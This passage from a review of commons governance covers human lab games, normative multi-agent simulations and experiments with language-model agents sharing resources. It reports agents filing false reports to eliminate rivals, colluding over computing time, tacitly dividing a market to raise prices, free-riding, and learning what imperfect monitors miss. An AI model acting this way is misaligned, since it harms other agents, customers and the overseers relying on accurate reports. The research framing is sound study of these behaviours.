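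The experiment had three versions. In the equal version, all four players chose at the same time, and each could take up to $30. In the other two, three players chose first and the fourth saw the result before choosing. The fourth player was either a "boss", who could take up to $30 like everyone else, or a "king", who could take everything that remained.

The cap matters a great deal to the players who move first. Suppose all three leave their money in the pool. A selfish boss takes $30 and earns $32.50, and the three workers earn $22.50 each. A selfish king takes the whole $120 and earns $40, and the three peasants earn nothing. A peasant can guarantee at least $10 by taking the full $30 at the start, so leaving it in the pool requires a trust in the king that workers don't need to have in a boss.

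| Version | Students (groups) | Group earnings, between a minimum of $40 and a maximum of $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Four equals | 36 (9) | Well above the minimum |
| Boss, limited to $30 | 32 (8) | Lower than among equals, but chance could easily explain the difference |
| King, no limit | 76 (19) | About $55, significantly lower than in either of the other versions |

With a king, each peasant left an average of $13.41 of the $30 they could have taken. That left about $70 for the king, who took about $48. These averages imply that a king earned about $21.60 and a peasant about $11, barely more than a peasant could have guaranteed by taking everything at once. Even the kings earned less than the $30 each person would have had if nobody had taken anything.

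Moving last therefore did little measurable harm in the common pool when the last player faced the same limit as the others, but it did harm when the researchers removed the limit. With only eight groups under a boss, though, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate effect, and bosses did lower earnings in a companion game about contributions.

The companion game had the same possible payoffs but a different starting point. Each player began with $10 of private money, and every dollar contributed became $3 in a shared fund. The king could take what the peasants had contributed. Peasants left him about as much to take as they had in the common pool, the equivalent of $15.84 each. But kings took only $0.63 from the fund on average, whereas in the common pool they took an average of $18.16 beyond their own $30. Groups earned about $71 when the money started out private and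 $55 when it started out in the common pool.

A player who cares only about the final payoffs should act the same way in both games. Cox and colleagues suggest that kings were responding to what the peasants had done. A contribution from private money looks like a gift, and a king may hesitate to seize it. In the common pool, peasants can only make the king's position worse than it was at the start, so he feels less obliged to them. James Andreoni found something similar in a 1995 experiment among equals, who cooperated more when the instructions described their choice as helping others rather than harming them.

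The researchers doubled the number of groups with kings after they noticed the striking difference between the two games, to check that it was not an accident of a small sample. Adding data to confirm a difference already seen makes the usual significance tests less reliable, so the size of the gap needs replication. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) has since adapted the games for language-model agents.

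The king also played only one round with the peasants, so they could not retaliate later, which would have been their only way to restrain him. Suppose instead that the pool refilled and the same four people kept playing. A king who took all $120 would gain $10 once. If the peasants then took their full $30 in every later round, he could earn only $10 a round instead of $30. By the condition for repeated games, sharing would be the better choice for any δ of at least one third.

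### Unequal positions over many rounds

Downstream players in irrigation games do have that means, because they can stop investing in the canal. Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas ran such games in a laboratory at Arizona State University and in villages in Thailand and Colombia.

In both the laboratory and the villages, groups did well only if upstream players left the others enough water to keep them investing in the canal. The researchers compared the upstream players to "stationary bandits", rulers who limit their theft because they plan to stay and steal again. Downstream players revolted only against very unequal shares, so their power to withhold investment did more to protect the canal than their own share of the water.

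Unlike most American undergraduates, people in the villages depend on shared resources in daily life. Finding the same pattern in both groups makes it less likely that the result reflects the habits of students.

Unequal power to punish appears to do less harm than unequal power to take. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) ran a public-goods game in which some players could punish more effectively than others. Unequal groups cooperated as much as equal groups with the same average effectiveness, and were about as efficient. The stronger punishers contributed about as much as the weaker ones, but punished more and earned more.

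The difference from the king game makes sense because a king earns money with every dollar he takes, while punishing costs the punisher something and brings no direct gain. The weaker players in the punishment game could also still punish, whereas nobody could do anything to the king. We can therefore infer little from the punishment game's result about an agent such as C in the computing pool, which nobody else can punish.

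### Comparison with the field studies

Participation was associated with better results in both the field and the laboratory. Communities whose users could help change the rules succeeded more often, and students who chose fines for themselves did far better than those who had fines without any discussion. The experiments also suggest why accountable monitors did so well in the field. Individuals acting alone punish the wrong people, sometimes on purpose, and a vote or a judge makes that harder.

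Evidence conflicts on how severe punishment should be. Lasting commons often begin with small penalties, but in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, when the records contained errors, students with strong punishment earned more than students with regular punishment. The laboratory conditions favoured severity. Nobody could leave the group, and no student could finish the session with negative earnings, so a mistaken punishment never ruined anyone. The students also had no way to appeal. In Valencia, a wrongly fined farmer can explain himself to the water court, which may let the community correct mistakes without relying on heavy fines for deterrence.

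Most of these games also used an unusual form of punishment, in which anonymous people could deduct money from one another at will. Communities more often rely on guards, known scales of fines and public hearings, and the people of Nkayi preferred to negotiate. Anonymity protects punishers from revenge, which a villager who reports a neighbour may face for years. It also hides the offender, who in a village would lose standing as well as money. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how readily people punish and understate how much disapproval alone can achieve.

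Small stakes and short horizons could bias the results in either direction. Ambrus and Greiner paid their students an average of 29 Australian dollars. People may give up a few dollars to be fair but not a season's crop, though they may also take more care to protect a crop than to win a game. The students also knew when the game would end, while many users of a real commons expect their children to keep using it.

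The biggest difference between laboratory experiments and real commons is that the laboratory's rules are fully enforced. The computer collected every fine and prevented anyone from taking more than the limit. Participants could not hide a withdrawal, bribe the record-keeper or refuse to pay, so in Hurwicz's terms they could play only the legal game. Field studies are therefore the better guide to whether an institution can survive people who try to get around it.

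## Simulations with programmed and trained agents

Computer scientists who build systems for programs from different owners can make breaking the rules impossible, as most laboratory games do, or they can leave it possible and punish violations afterwards. They studied this choice for years before language models could act as agents, using simulated agents that they programmed directly or trained by trial and error.

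### Rules written as software

A normative multi-agent system is a group of software agents governed by norms, which state what each agent may, must or must not do. An agent might still break a norm if it gains by doing so. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* describes two kinds of enforcement. A controller can prevent forbidden actions, or it can let the agents act and then reward or penalize them.

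If a controller blocks a violation, nobody has to detect it later and no innocent agent is punished for it. But a controller can block only what passes through it, and its designer has to describe the forbidden action in advance. The scheduler in the computing pool can refuse A's eleventh unit, but it can't detect whether A's owner has registered a second account to collect another ten. It would also refuse the eleventh unit in an emergency, whereas if violations were fined instead, A could take the unit and pay the fine.

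An electronic institution defines the roles agents can hold and the moves open to each. In an electronic auction, for example, bidders can make offers but only the auctioneer can close the sale. In the early 2000s, Esteva and colleagues created ISLANDER, a formal language for specifying such institutions, and AMELI, software that runs them. Researchers have since used governance graphs to apply a similar idea to language-model agents.

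*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) turns six of Ostrom's eight principles into formal rules. It distinguishes what an agent can physically do, what it has the power to do and what it is permitted to do. An agent has the power to do something if its action counts under the rules, as an umpire's decision does and a spectator's doesn't. An outsider can request resources, but the system blocks this kind of violation because the outsider lacks the power to make the request count. Any agent can physically take more than its allocation, so the system has to detect and punish that.

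An agent can also have the power to do something without having permission to do it. In one version of the rules, an agent called the gatekeeper has the power to exclude any member, but is permitted to do so only after that member has committed a set number of offences. An earlier exclusion would take effect but would break the rules.

Another agent, the head, appoints the gatekeeper and the monitor, shares out the resource, imposes sanctions and by default decides appeals against them. The rules require it to announce votes correctly. In the simulation, however, the only violation any agent could commit was taking too much. The experiments therefore tested how well the rules governed ordinary users, but not whether they could restrain a dishonest head.

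### How long the resource lasted

Pitt and colleagues wrote the rules in the Event Calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events. For example, if the monitor reports that a member took more than its ration, the member's count of offences rises by one and the head gains the power to sanction it. A sanctioned member loses the power to request resources. For the experiments, the researchers rewrote these rules as ordinary program code.

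The simulated pool held up to 10,000 units and started full. It refilled at a low, moderate or high rate that changed every 50 steps. One hundred members and 20 outsiders drew on it for up to 500 steps, and half of the outsiders took units illegally. Members usually asked for about 50 units a step. They received them either through a queue, in which those at the front got all they asked for, or through a ration that capped each member's share.

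In the easier setting, every member followed the rules. In the harder one, half the members could take up to 20 percent more than their allocation, and 5 percent of members took too much or too little by mistake. The researchers ran each combination of principles 100 times. The last column of the table compares the agents' total take with the most they could have taken in 500 steps, about 2 million units.

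| Members | Principles in force | What happened | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | Boundaries, with close watch on outsiders | Every pool ran dry after about 140 steps | 30% |
| All comply | The same, plus a method for sharing out units | A fifth of the pools lasted more than twice as long | 39% |
| All comply | The same, plus a vote on the method | Every pool lasted to the end | Nearly 100% |
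| Half overdraw, some mistakes | The same three principles | Four-fifths of the pools ran dry before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 38% |
| Half overdraw, some mistakes | The same, plus monitoring, with exclusion for a first offence | Very few pools ran dry, but far more than 50 members lost their place | 50% |
| Half overdraw, some mistakes | The same, but with graduated sanctions | No pool ran dry | 77% |
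| Half overdraw, some mistakes | The same, plus appeals | Very few pools ran dry, and more members stayed | 79% |

The experiment changed both who chose the method and how often they reviewed it, so the increase from 39 percent to nearly 100 percent can't be attributed solely to letting users choose their own rules. The members voted at every step, while the outside authority used the same reasoning but reviewed the method only every 50 steps. An outside authority that reviewed it at every step might have done just as well.

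The results for graduated sanctions are easier to explain. Suppose that mistakes fall on members at random, that half of them are overdraws, and that the monitor checks a tenth of the members at each step. The chance of catching an honest member's mistake is then 0.25 percent at any one step, but 71 percent at least once in 500 steps. Exclusion for a first offence would therefore eventually remove most honest members. Under graduated sanctions, a member served three suspensions before exclusion, and the chance of four reports in 500 steps is only about 4 percent. These reports are accurate, but they harm an agent that is trying to comply in much the same way as false alarms.

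Graduated sanctions also worked because the researchers had programmed agents to reconsider after a suspension and possibly comply more. Appeals weakened this effect slightly because the head upheld an appeal if the monitor had not reported the member in the previous 30 steps. Some deliberate offenders therefore won their appeals and had less reason to change.

Monitoring alone could empty a pool. Each check used 50 units, about as much as a member requested in one step, so ten checks a step used 500 units, about an eighth of what all the agents could have taken. When every member complied, ten checks a step emptied every pool before step 150, while nearly all the pools survived with one check a step. When half of the members overdrew deliberately and nobody made mistakes, 70 percent of the pools survived with ten checks a step and none survived with one. The right amount of monitoring therefore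 depends on how many agents break the rules, which a designer may not know before monitoring them.

Pitt and colleagues concluded that the principles are necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution, but their results support a narrower claim. When every member complied, three principles were enough and close monitoring did harm. The simulation also left out nested organizations and had no outside government that could interfere.

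*Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2024 lecture by Pitt and Mertzani, still lists the relationship between several institutions as an open problem. Their example is rice farming in Bali. If neighbours all plant at the same time, a shared fallow period controls pests, but everyone needs water at once. Yields were highest when water temples coordinated planting at a level between the local farmers' association and the whole catchment. Pitt and Mertzani also warn that if members can change every rule, including the rule for making changes, they may end up with rules that contradict one another.

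### Monitors with limited sensors

The monitor in these experiments never misread a draw. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout studied less capable monitors in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2013). Such a monitor may be unable to distinguish some histories of a system from others. If an agent broke a norm in one of two indistinguishable histories and kept it in the other, the monitor cannot tell whether a violation occurred. They examined what a monitor can establish with certainty, whereas the earlier calculations with p and q concern how often it is right.

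Suppose each agent in the computing pool has a meter that rounds every draw down to a multiple of four. Draws of 8 to 11 units read as 8, and draws of 12 to 15 read as 12. If the rule is "at most ten units an hour", a reading of 12 proves a violation, but a reading of 8 could come from an agent that kept the rule or from one that broke it by drawing 11.

The owners could buy a better meter or change the rule to one the existing meter can check. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to find a substitute rule that a given monitor can check perfectly and that misses as few violations of the original as possible. In the pool, that substitute is "at most 11 units an hour". Every agent that breaks it has also broken the original rule, so no compliant agent receives a penalty.

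But the agents may learn that they can safely take 11. Four agents would then draw 44 units an hour from a pool that gains 40, and the reserve of 100 would be gone after 25 hours. A stricter substitute, "at most seven units an hour", would catch every draw above ten and protect the reserve. It would also stop each agent from taking three harmless units an hour, so the four together would give up 12 of the 40 units that arrive each hour. A better meter may cost the owners less than that loss.

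If the only sensor shows the combined draw of A, B and C, the owners can check only a limit on the total, such as 30 units. This limit can protect the reserve, but neither the total nor the reserve level shows which agent took too much. Even a total of 30 does not prove that each agent kept to ten, because one may have taken 15 and another five.

### Agents that learn to exclude one another

Pitt's agents followed rules that the researchers had written. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead begins by acting at random, receives a numerical reward for some results, and gradually learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Researchers can use this method to study what agents do with a shared resource when nobody has told them how to behave.

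In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues put 12 agents on a grid where apples grew. A missing apple had a 10 percent chance of growing back at each step if more than four apples remained nearby, a 1 percent chance if only one or two remained, and no chance if none did. Each agent saw only part of the grid and earned a reward for every apple it collected. It could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, but it earned no direct reward for doing so.

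A single agent on a small grid learned to harvest without exhausting the apples, but groups did not, at least at first. For about 900 rounds, they moved clumsily and left plenty of apples to grow back. Then they learned to harvest efficiently and stripped the grid, until they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. After about 1,500 rounds, they began to use the beam more, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

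The apples recovered because agents fired the beam at rivals to get the apples for themselves, which left fewer agents harvesting at any one time. The agents had no rule against overharvesting and did not use the beam to punish it, so the recovery was not the start of an institution. Exclusion had a similar effect in Pitt's simulation, where the pool filled up after many members had lost their place. A designer who looked only at the condition of the resource could mistake the removal of its users for successful governance.

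In another experiment, only one of the 12 agents had the beam. That agent took control of a territory, generally kept the apples there healthy and collected more than the others, who exhausted the apples in the rest of the grid. Unequal power to punish did little harm in the laboratory game described earlier, but punishers in that game gained nothing directly, whereas the beam gave its owner exclusive use of part of the resource.

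Agents with equal abilities could also get unequal results. When every agent had a beam and walls divided the grid into regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the harvest. Its advantage faded if the regions were equally productive but lasted if one was richer. Late in training, an agent that used the beam earned more than one that did not, whatever the others did, but the group would have earned the most if seven agents had not used it.

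### Learning to punish

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave agents a rule and a reason to enforce it, and trained them to gather berries worth four points each. One kind of berry was poisonous and, after a delay of 100 steps, cut the value of later berries to one point. Because of the delay, agents trained without a rule never learned to avoid the poisonous berries.

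In a second condition, an agent that ate the poisonous berry received a mark that only the other agents could see. An agent that punished another normally lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. If the target was marked, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Agents first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then became better at punishing marked ones, and finally learned to avoid the berry. A berry earned four points, so eating a forbidden one lowered an agent's expected score once the chance of punishment exceeded about 11 percent.

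A third condition also prohibited a harmless berry. This "silly rule" had no direct benefit, but for part of the training, groups with it earned more than groups with only the useful rule. They had more violations to practise on, so they learned to punish sooner, and prompt punishment taught agents to avoid the poison. After correction for multiple comparisons, the advantage was clear in only two of ten training periods. The result supports giving learning agents practice at enforcement, but not adding pointless rules to a system whose agents already know how to enforce the useful ones.

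The berries were plentiful, so the agents were not competing for them. Punishment helped each agent learn what was bad for itself, whereas in a commons it has to stop agents from benefiting themselves at others' expense. Köster and colleagues also point out that they supplied both the rule and a large reward for enforcing it, so they did not show that punishment would arise on its own. In the groups without a rule, where punishment was never rewarded, agents quickly stopped using it.

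Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the content of the rule emerge from the agents' behaviour. All the agents could read a shared record of each occasion on which one agent could have punished another. The record included what the first agent saw at the time and whether it punished the other. Each agent used the record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. The researchers also gave each agent a built-in motivation to punish what the group disapproved of.

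Agents that saw a behaviour punished began to punish it too, so chance patterns in early punishment reinforced themselves. In two collective-action problems, groups of these agents learned to free-ride less and earned more. They could agree on what counted as a violation without anyone announcing a limit in advance. Their owners also did not have to reveal what each agent was trying to achieve, which matters if the owners are competitors. But because the process strengthened whatever pattern appeared early, a group could settle on a worse norm than others it might have reached.

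The method could also produce errors when power is unequal, because it recorded a decision not to punish as approval. If agents did not punish a strong agent because it might retaliate, others could learn to treat the strong agent's conduct as acceptable. A designer could reduce this risk by letting agents report disapproval without having to punish the offender.

### What the designers supplied

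In 2025 and 2026, much of the research on agents turned to language models. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, warn that this work may overlook and repeat earlier research on multi-agent systems. They also explain that designers wrote down a traditional agent's beliefs, goals and plans, whereas a language-model agent draws on its instructions, memory and tools, and on knowledge from its training that is hard to inspect.

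The older simulations show what can happen under the particular options and rewards that their designers chose. Perolat's agents could move, turn, stand still or fire a beam, but could not propose a limit or complain to an official. Köster's agents punished offenders because the researchers had rewarded them for it. A language-model agent can negotiate, make excuses or look for actions that the designer forgot to prohibit, and it doesn't receive a fixed number of points for enforcing a rule. Experiments with language models are therefore needed to find out whether an agent will punish an offender even if doing so leaves the agent worse off.

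## Experiments on whether language-model agents sanction one another

Users of long-lasting human commons usually watched one another and penalized those who took too much. Language-model agents could do the same, but only if they notice violations and are willing to give something up to punish violators.

### A fishery without sanctions

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five copies of one language model fish the same lake for 12 months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, the lake holds only 50 tons the next month, and the same catch would empty it. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. They can complain about a greedy agent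 but cannot fine or exclude it.

The researchers tested 15 models on the fishery and on two equivalent tasks, one about a pasture and one about a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 percent of runs, and most models never did. Communication reduced overuse by 21 percent, and negotiation made up 62 percent of what the agents said.

Later models have had mixed results. When Borah gave four equal agents a shared pool, GPT-5 and o3 kept it going for 12 rounds in every run, while o4-mini did so in only 40 percent of runs. But the much weaker GPT-4o-mini also succeeded every time, which suggests that the game was easier than GovSim. As in the human version, leaving $3 in the pool cost an agent only 25 cents, whereas fish left in GovSim's lake earn nothing that month.

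Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, stayed closer to the original fishery and used eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The lake could supply 50 units a round, and the five agents needed only 35 to survive. Even so, only 52.5 percent of runs lasted 12 rounds without an agent starving. That rose to 75 percent when the agents could write and vote on laws and a program carried out those that passed, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

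### Groups that can reward and punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents will pay to enforce cooperation. It adapts the human experiment in which players could move to a group with punishment. In its version, SanctSim, seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's fund. The program multiplies the fund by 1.6 and shares it equally among the group's members, as in the human game.

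Members of the sanctioning group also get 20 tokens that they can keep or spend on one another. As before, each token spent gives another member one token or takes three away.

If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed token returns only 0.23 to its contributor, so an agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens ends up about 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them. The other six could deter this by spending just one token each on punishment, which would take 18 tokens from the free rider.

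The agents saw accurate records of everyone's contributions, but they could not talk, and the program reshuffled their identities every round. An agent could punish a low contribution as soon as it saw one, but it could not recognize the offender a round later or build a reputation of its own. The instructions did not tell the agents to cooperate or to maximize their earnings.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per 100 rewards | Contributed 5 or less |
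|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 166 | Near zero by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 6 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 5 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 8 | 51% |
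| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 60 | 69% |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did, but it almost always rewarded others, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. In contrast, o1-mini usually avoided the sanctioning group and contributed little or nothing in 69 percent of its choices. Its stated reason was that contributing nothing would earn it the most when there were no sanctions.

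Llama's agents probably lost tokens to punishment despite the low ratio. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so an average contribution of 18.7 should have left each agent with about 51 tokens a round, but they earned 46.8. Punishment destroys four tokens for every one spent, so this gap would mean about one token of punishment per agent each round, alongside some 18 tokens of rewards. GPT-4o's agents contributed less but never punished, and they earned slightly more, 48.1 tokens a round.

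Rewards can encourage contributions only if larger contributors receive more rewards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether the models understood deterrence or simply preferred friendly interactions.

The models are old, as the researchers ran them between January and March 2025. They could afford only one run each of o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning, but the patterns for Llama and o1-mini persisted when they varied the game's parameters and retold the instructions as a story.

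The paper's conclusion that reasoning models cooperate less may also depend on the game. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, repeated the GovSim experiments and found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size. In GovSim, even a selfish agent has a reason to leave fish to catch later, so better planning helps the group. In SanctSim, a selfish agent gains by keeping its tokens unless it expects the others to respond.

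### Punishment that does not raise contributions

Most models in SanctSim punished too rarely to show what punishment does. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared groups that could punish with groups that could not. Four copies of a model played ten rounds, and each token a player contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player. In the punishment condition, players saw one another's contributions after contributing and could spend one token to take three from another player. People in such experiments contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round when punishment is available.

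Teo tested six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. None contributed more when agents could punish one another. A positive number in the last column of the table means that agents who contributed more received more punishment.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
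|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Three of the six model sizes punished the wrong agents, and only the largest clearly targeted low contributors. The agents were no more likely to punish after being punished themselves, whereas people sometimes punish cooperators in revenge. The 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions targeted high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

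The evidence on targeting is weaker than the evidence that punishment brought no gain. The 7-billion-parameter version targeted low contributors in the first round but high contributors over the whole game, and the results changed with the wording. Teo therefore treats the targeting as a secondary finding that needs replication. When the program could not read a reply, it recorded a decision not to punish, so the agents may have punished more than the data show.

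*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran a broader test, using nearly the same game with 12 small open models. Punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53 percent of the endowment. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions, though those falls could themselves have provoked more punishment.

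Some models contribute almost everything without punishment, which explains part of the difference from people. When people cannot punish, their contributions usually decline over the rounds, and punishment can prevent that decline. Four of Bin Tareaf's models were already contributing at least 97 percent of their tokens by the last round without punishment, so punishment could hardly have raised their contributions. This does not explain Teo's results, because those agents were contributing between 8 and 16 tokens out of 20.

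Punishment can work among language-model agents. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a game where agents punished one another early on and the group then sustained higher contributions without further punishment. This case was chosen to illustrate a successful simulation, so it does not show how often such successes occur.

Agents that write their own rules also seem reluctant to punish one another directly. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups deliberated over rules in 30 runs and never proposed that one agent pay to punish another. They proposed penalties, but left it to the simulation or an overseer to impose them.

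Rehm found a similar reluctance when a law would harm a particular agent. Laws that would exile an agent named in the preview made up 17 percent of proposals, but only 1.6 percent of these exile laws passed, compared with 35 percent of catch limits. In a controlled test, voters approved the same exile law 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent to be exiled, and 55 percent of the time when the exile would happen only in a later round. Exile in this fishery mainly left fewer agents to feed, so these votes are only indirect evidence about how agents would treat an offender.

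### Gossip and withheld help

Agents can also sanction an offender by refusing to help it, without giving anything up themselves. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a donation game. In each round, one agent decides whether to pay a cost c to give another a larger benefit b. Each agent then switches roles and gets a new partner. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor.

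Without information about past behaviour, a selfish agent has no reason to help. With gossip, the recipient tells everyone what the donor did. If agents help only those with a good record, a donor who pays c now can expect b in the next round. Cooperation is then stable if

δb ≥ c

where δ is again the discount factor. If helping costs 1 and brings the recipient 5, agents need a δ of only 0.2.

Four reasoning models never helped when there was no gossip. With gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode always helped and o4-mini did so 98 percent of the time, while Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B helped about 70 percent of the time. When the game had a known end, the reasoning models also mostly refused to help, as theory predicts for selfish players, but some chat models still helped.

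This result differs from SanctSim's, where reasoning models often did badly. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such models respond more closely to incentives and are not inherently less cooperative. But they told their agents to pursue their own long-term interest, while SanctSim's instructions gave no goal, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of reputation.

When punishing an offender means giving up some of its own payoff, each agent would rather leave the punishing to others. Withholding help avoids this problem because a donor who refuses to help an offender keeps what it would have given up. In the experiment, agents helped a persistent defector less and less as criticism of it spread. When two attackers praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else, the other agents still earned more than the attackers with most of the models, partly because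 they compared the gossip with their own experience.

Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced written gossip with a good-or-bad rating of 0 or 1 and did not tell agents what the numbers meant. Gossip, like any record of past conduct, also depends on agents keeping the same names over time, which SanctSim's agents did not do.

### False reports against rivals

Agents that hesitate to punish when it leaves them worse off may be much more willing when punishment removes a competitor. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another for breaking rules in three simulations: a social media market, a contest between chatbots, and a fishery adapted from GovSim. At first, any report removed the accused agent from the simulation.

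Half the agents in each group were "bad". The researchers created some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations or to reporting. In the social media and chatbot simulations, these agents filed false reports, and good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same agents reported mostly real violations. A fishing agent benefits from removing a rival that takes too many fish, whereas a marketing agent benefits from removing any rival.

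When the researchers instead created bad agents by telling them to win at all costs, false reports were common in the fishery too, and most of its agents were gone within three rounds.

Checking each report with a small language model helped in all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. But a false accuser could try again in the next round. Removing accusers whose reports failed the check stopped this, though it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes.

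The most reliable method gave each agent a reputation as a reporter:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of reports that passed the check, f is the number that failed, and k sets how heavily failures count. An agent starts at 2/3. If k is 3, one false report cuts its reputation to 1/3, and it needs six accurate reports to recover. After a second false report it needs 18 in all. Reports from agents with low reputations carry less weight and may not trigger a check at all. This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. It applies graduated sanctions to the accusers, so an agent that makes an honest mistake loses some influence but stays in the group.

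### Norms or trained politeness

In SanctSim, GPT-4o contributed without ever punishing. A model that behaves this way might be following a norm, in which case it would expect others to contribute and respond when they did not. It might also just be polite because its developers trained it to be agreeable. Its behavior would look the same in both cases as long as everyone cooperated.

Some of the evidence suggests that training affects how much models contribute. Teo compared versions of Qwen 2.5 before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned versions contributed more at the start, and no other setting affected opening contributions as much.

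The cooperation is also fragile. Bin Tareaf found that listing two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points, although the words and payoffs stayed the same. Telling agents that they were self-interested ended cooperation in two other models. In Rehm's fishery, adding one sentence could raise the rate at which agents voted for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent.

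A selfish newcomer makes a norm harder to maintain. When Piatti and colleagues added one to groups of GPT-4o agents in GovSim, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent and catches became much less equal. In one run, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less, as a norm should lead them to do, but on average they did not protect the resource.

Stating a norm is not enough when agents gain by breaking it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for a limited supply of cheap computing time. Sometimes two agents favoured each other and delayed the rest. Across the paper's competition experiments, warnings and instructions to behave fairly often failed when nothing in the environment enforced them.

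Changing a game's payoffs can show whether an agent understands the situation or is acting out of habit. Bin Tareaf used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in the altered version the second player got 40 points for rejecting. An agent that followed the payoffs would reject any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models, the only one trained to reason, used 40 as its cutoff. Another accepted every offer, even one of 10 points, when rejecting it would have earned 40.

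The same idea would work in SanctSim. If the multiplier fell from 1.6 to 0.8, seven agents that each contributed 20 tokens would each get back only 16. An agent that cared about the group's earnings would stop contributing, while a merely polite one might keep going because contributing looks cooperative.

A second change would restore the multiplier, give agents permanent names and add a program that never contributes. Agents with a norm should punish this free rider or move to a group without it, while continuing to treat the others well. This should hold even when the researchers reorder the options or somewhat increase the payoff an agent gives up to punish. Polite agents would keep rewarding everyone, including the free rider.

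The test should also include false alarms like those in the experiment with Australian students, because SanctSim's agents always saw accurate records of contributions. It could then show whether agents wait for a second bad record before punishing.

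## Experiments on rules enforced on language-model agents from outside

If agents seldom punish offenders themselves, a designer can have a program do it, since a program needs no incentive to punish. The designer then has to know whether the penalties change what agents do, and whether a clearly written rule would have been enough without penalties.

### Two firms that divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested such a program on agents that ran competing firms. Cooperation between these agents harms customers, because firms that avoid competing with each other raise prices. The market is copied from an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which language-model agents learned to divide a market between them without communicating.

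Two firms sell two products, A and B. Each round, both firms choose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and the price of a product falls as its supply rises. Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, while firm 2's costs are reversed. The agents running the firms see the recent history of quantities, prices and profits, and keep notes from one round to the next. Their instructions are to maximize their own firm's long-run profit.

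In Lin's version, the price of each product is $100 minus half the number of units of it sold. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. The price of each product is about $63, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800.

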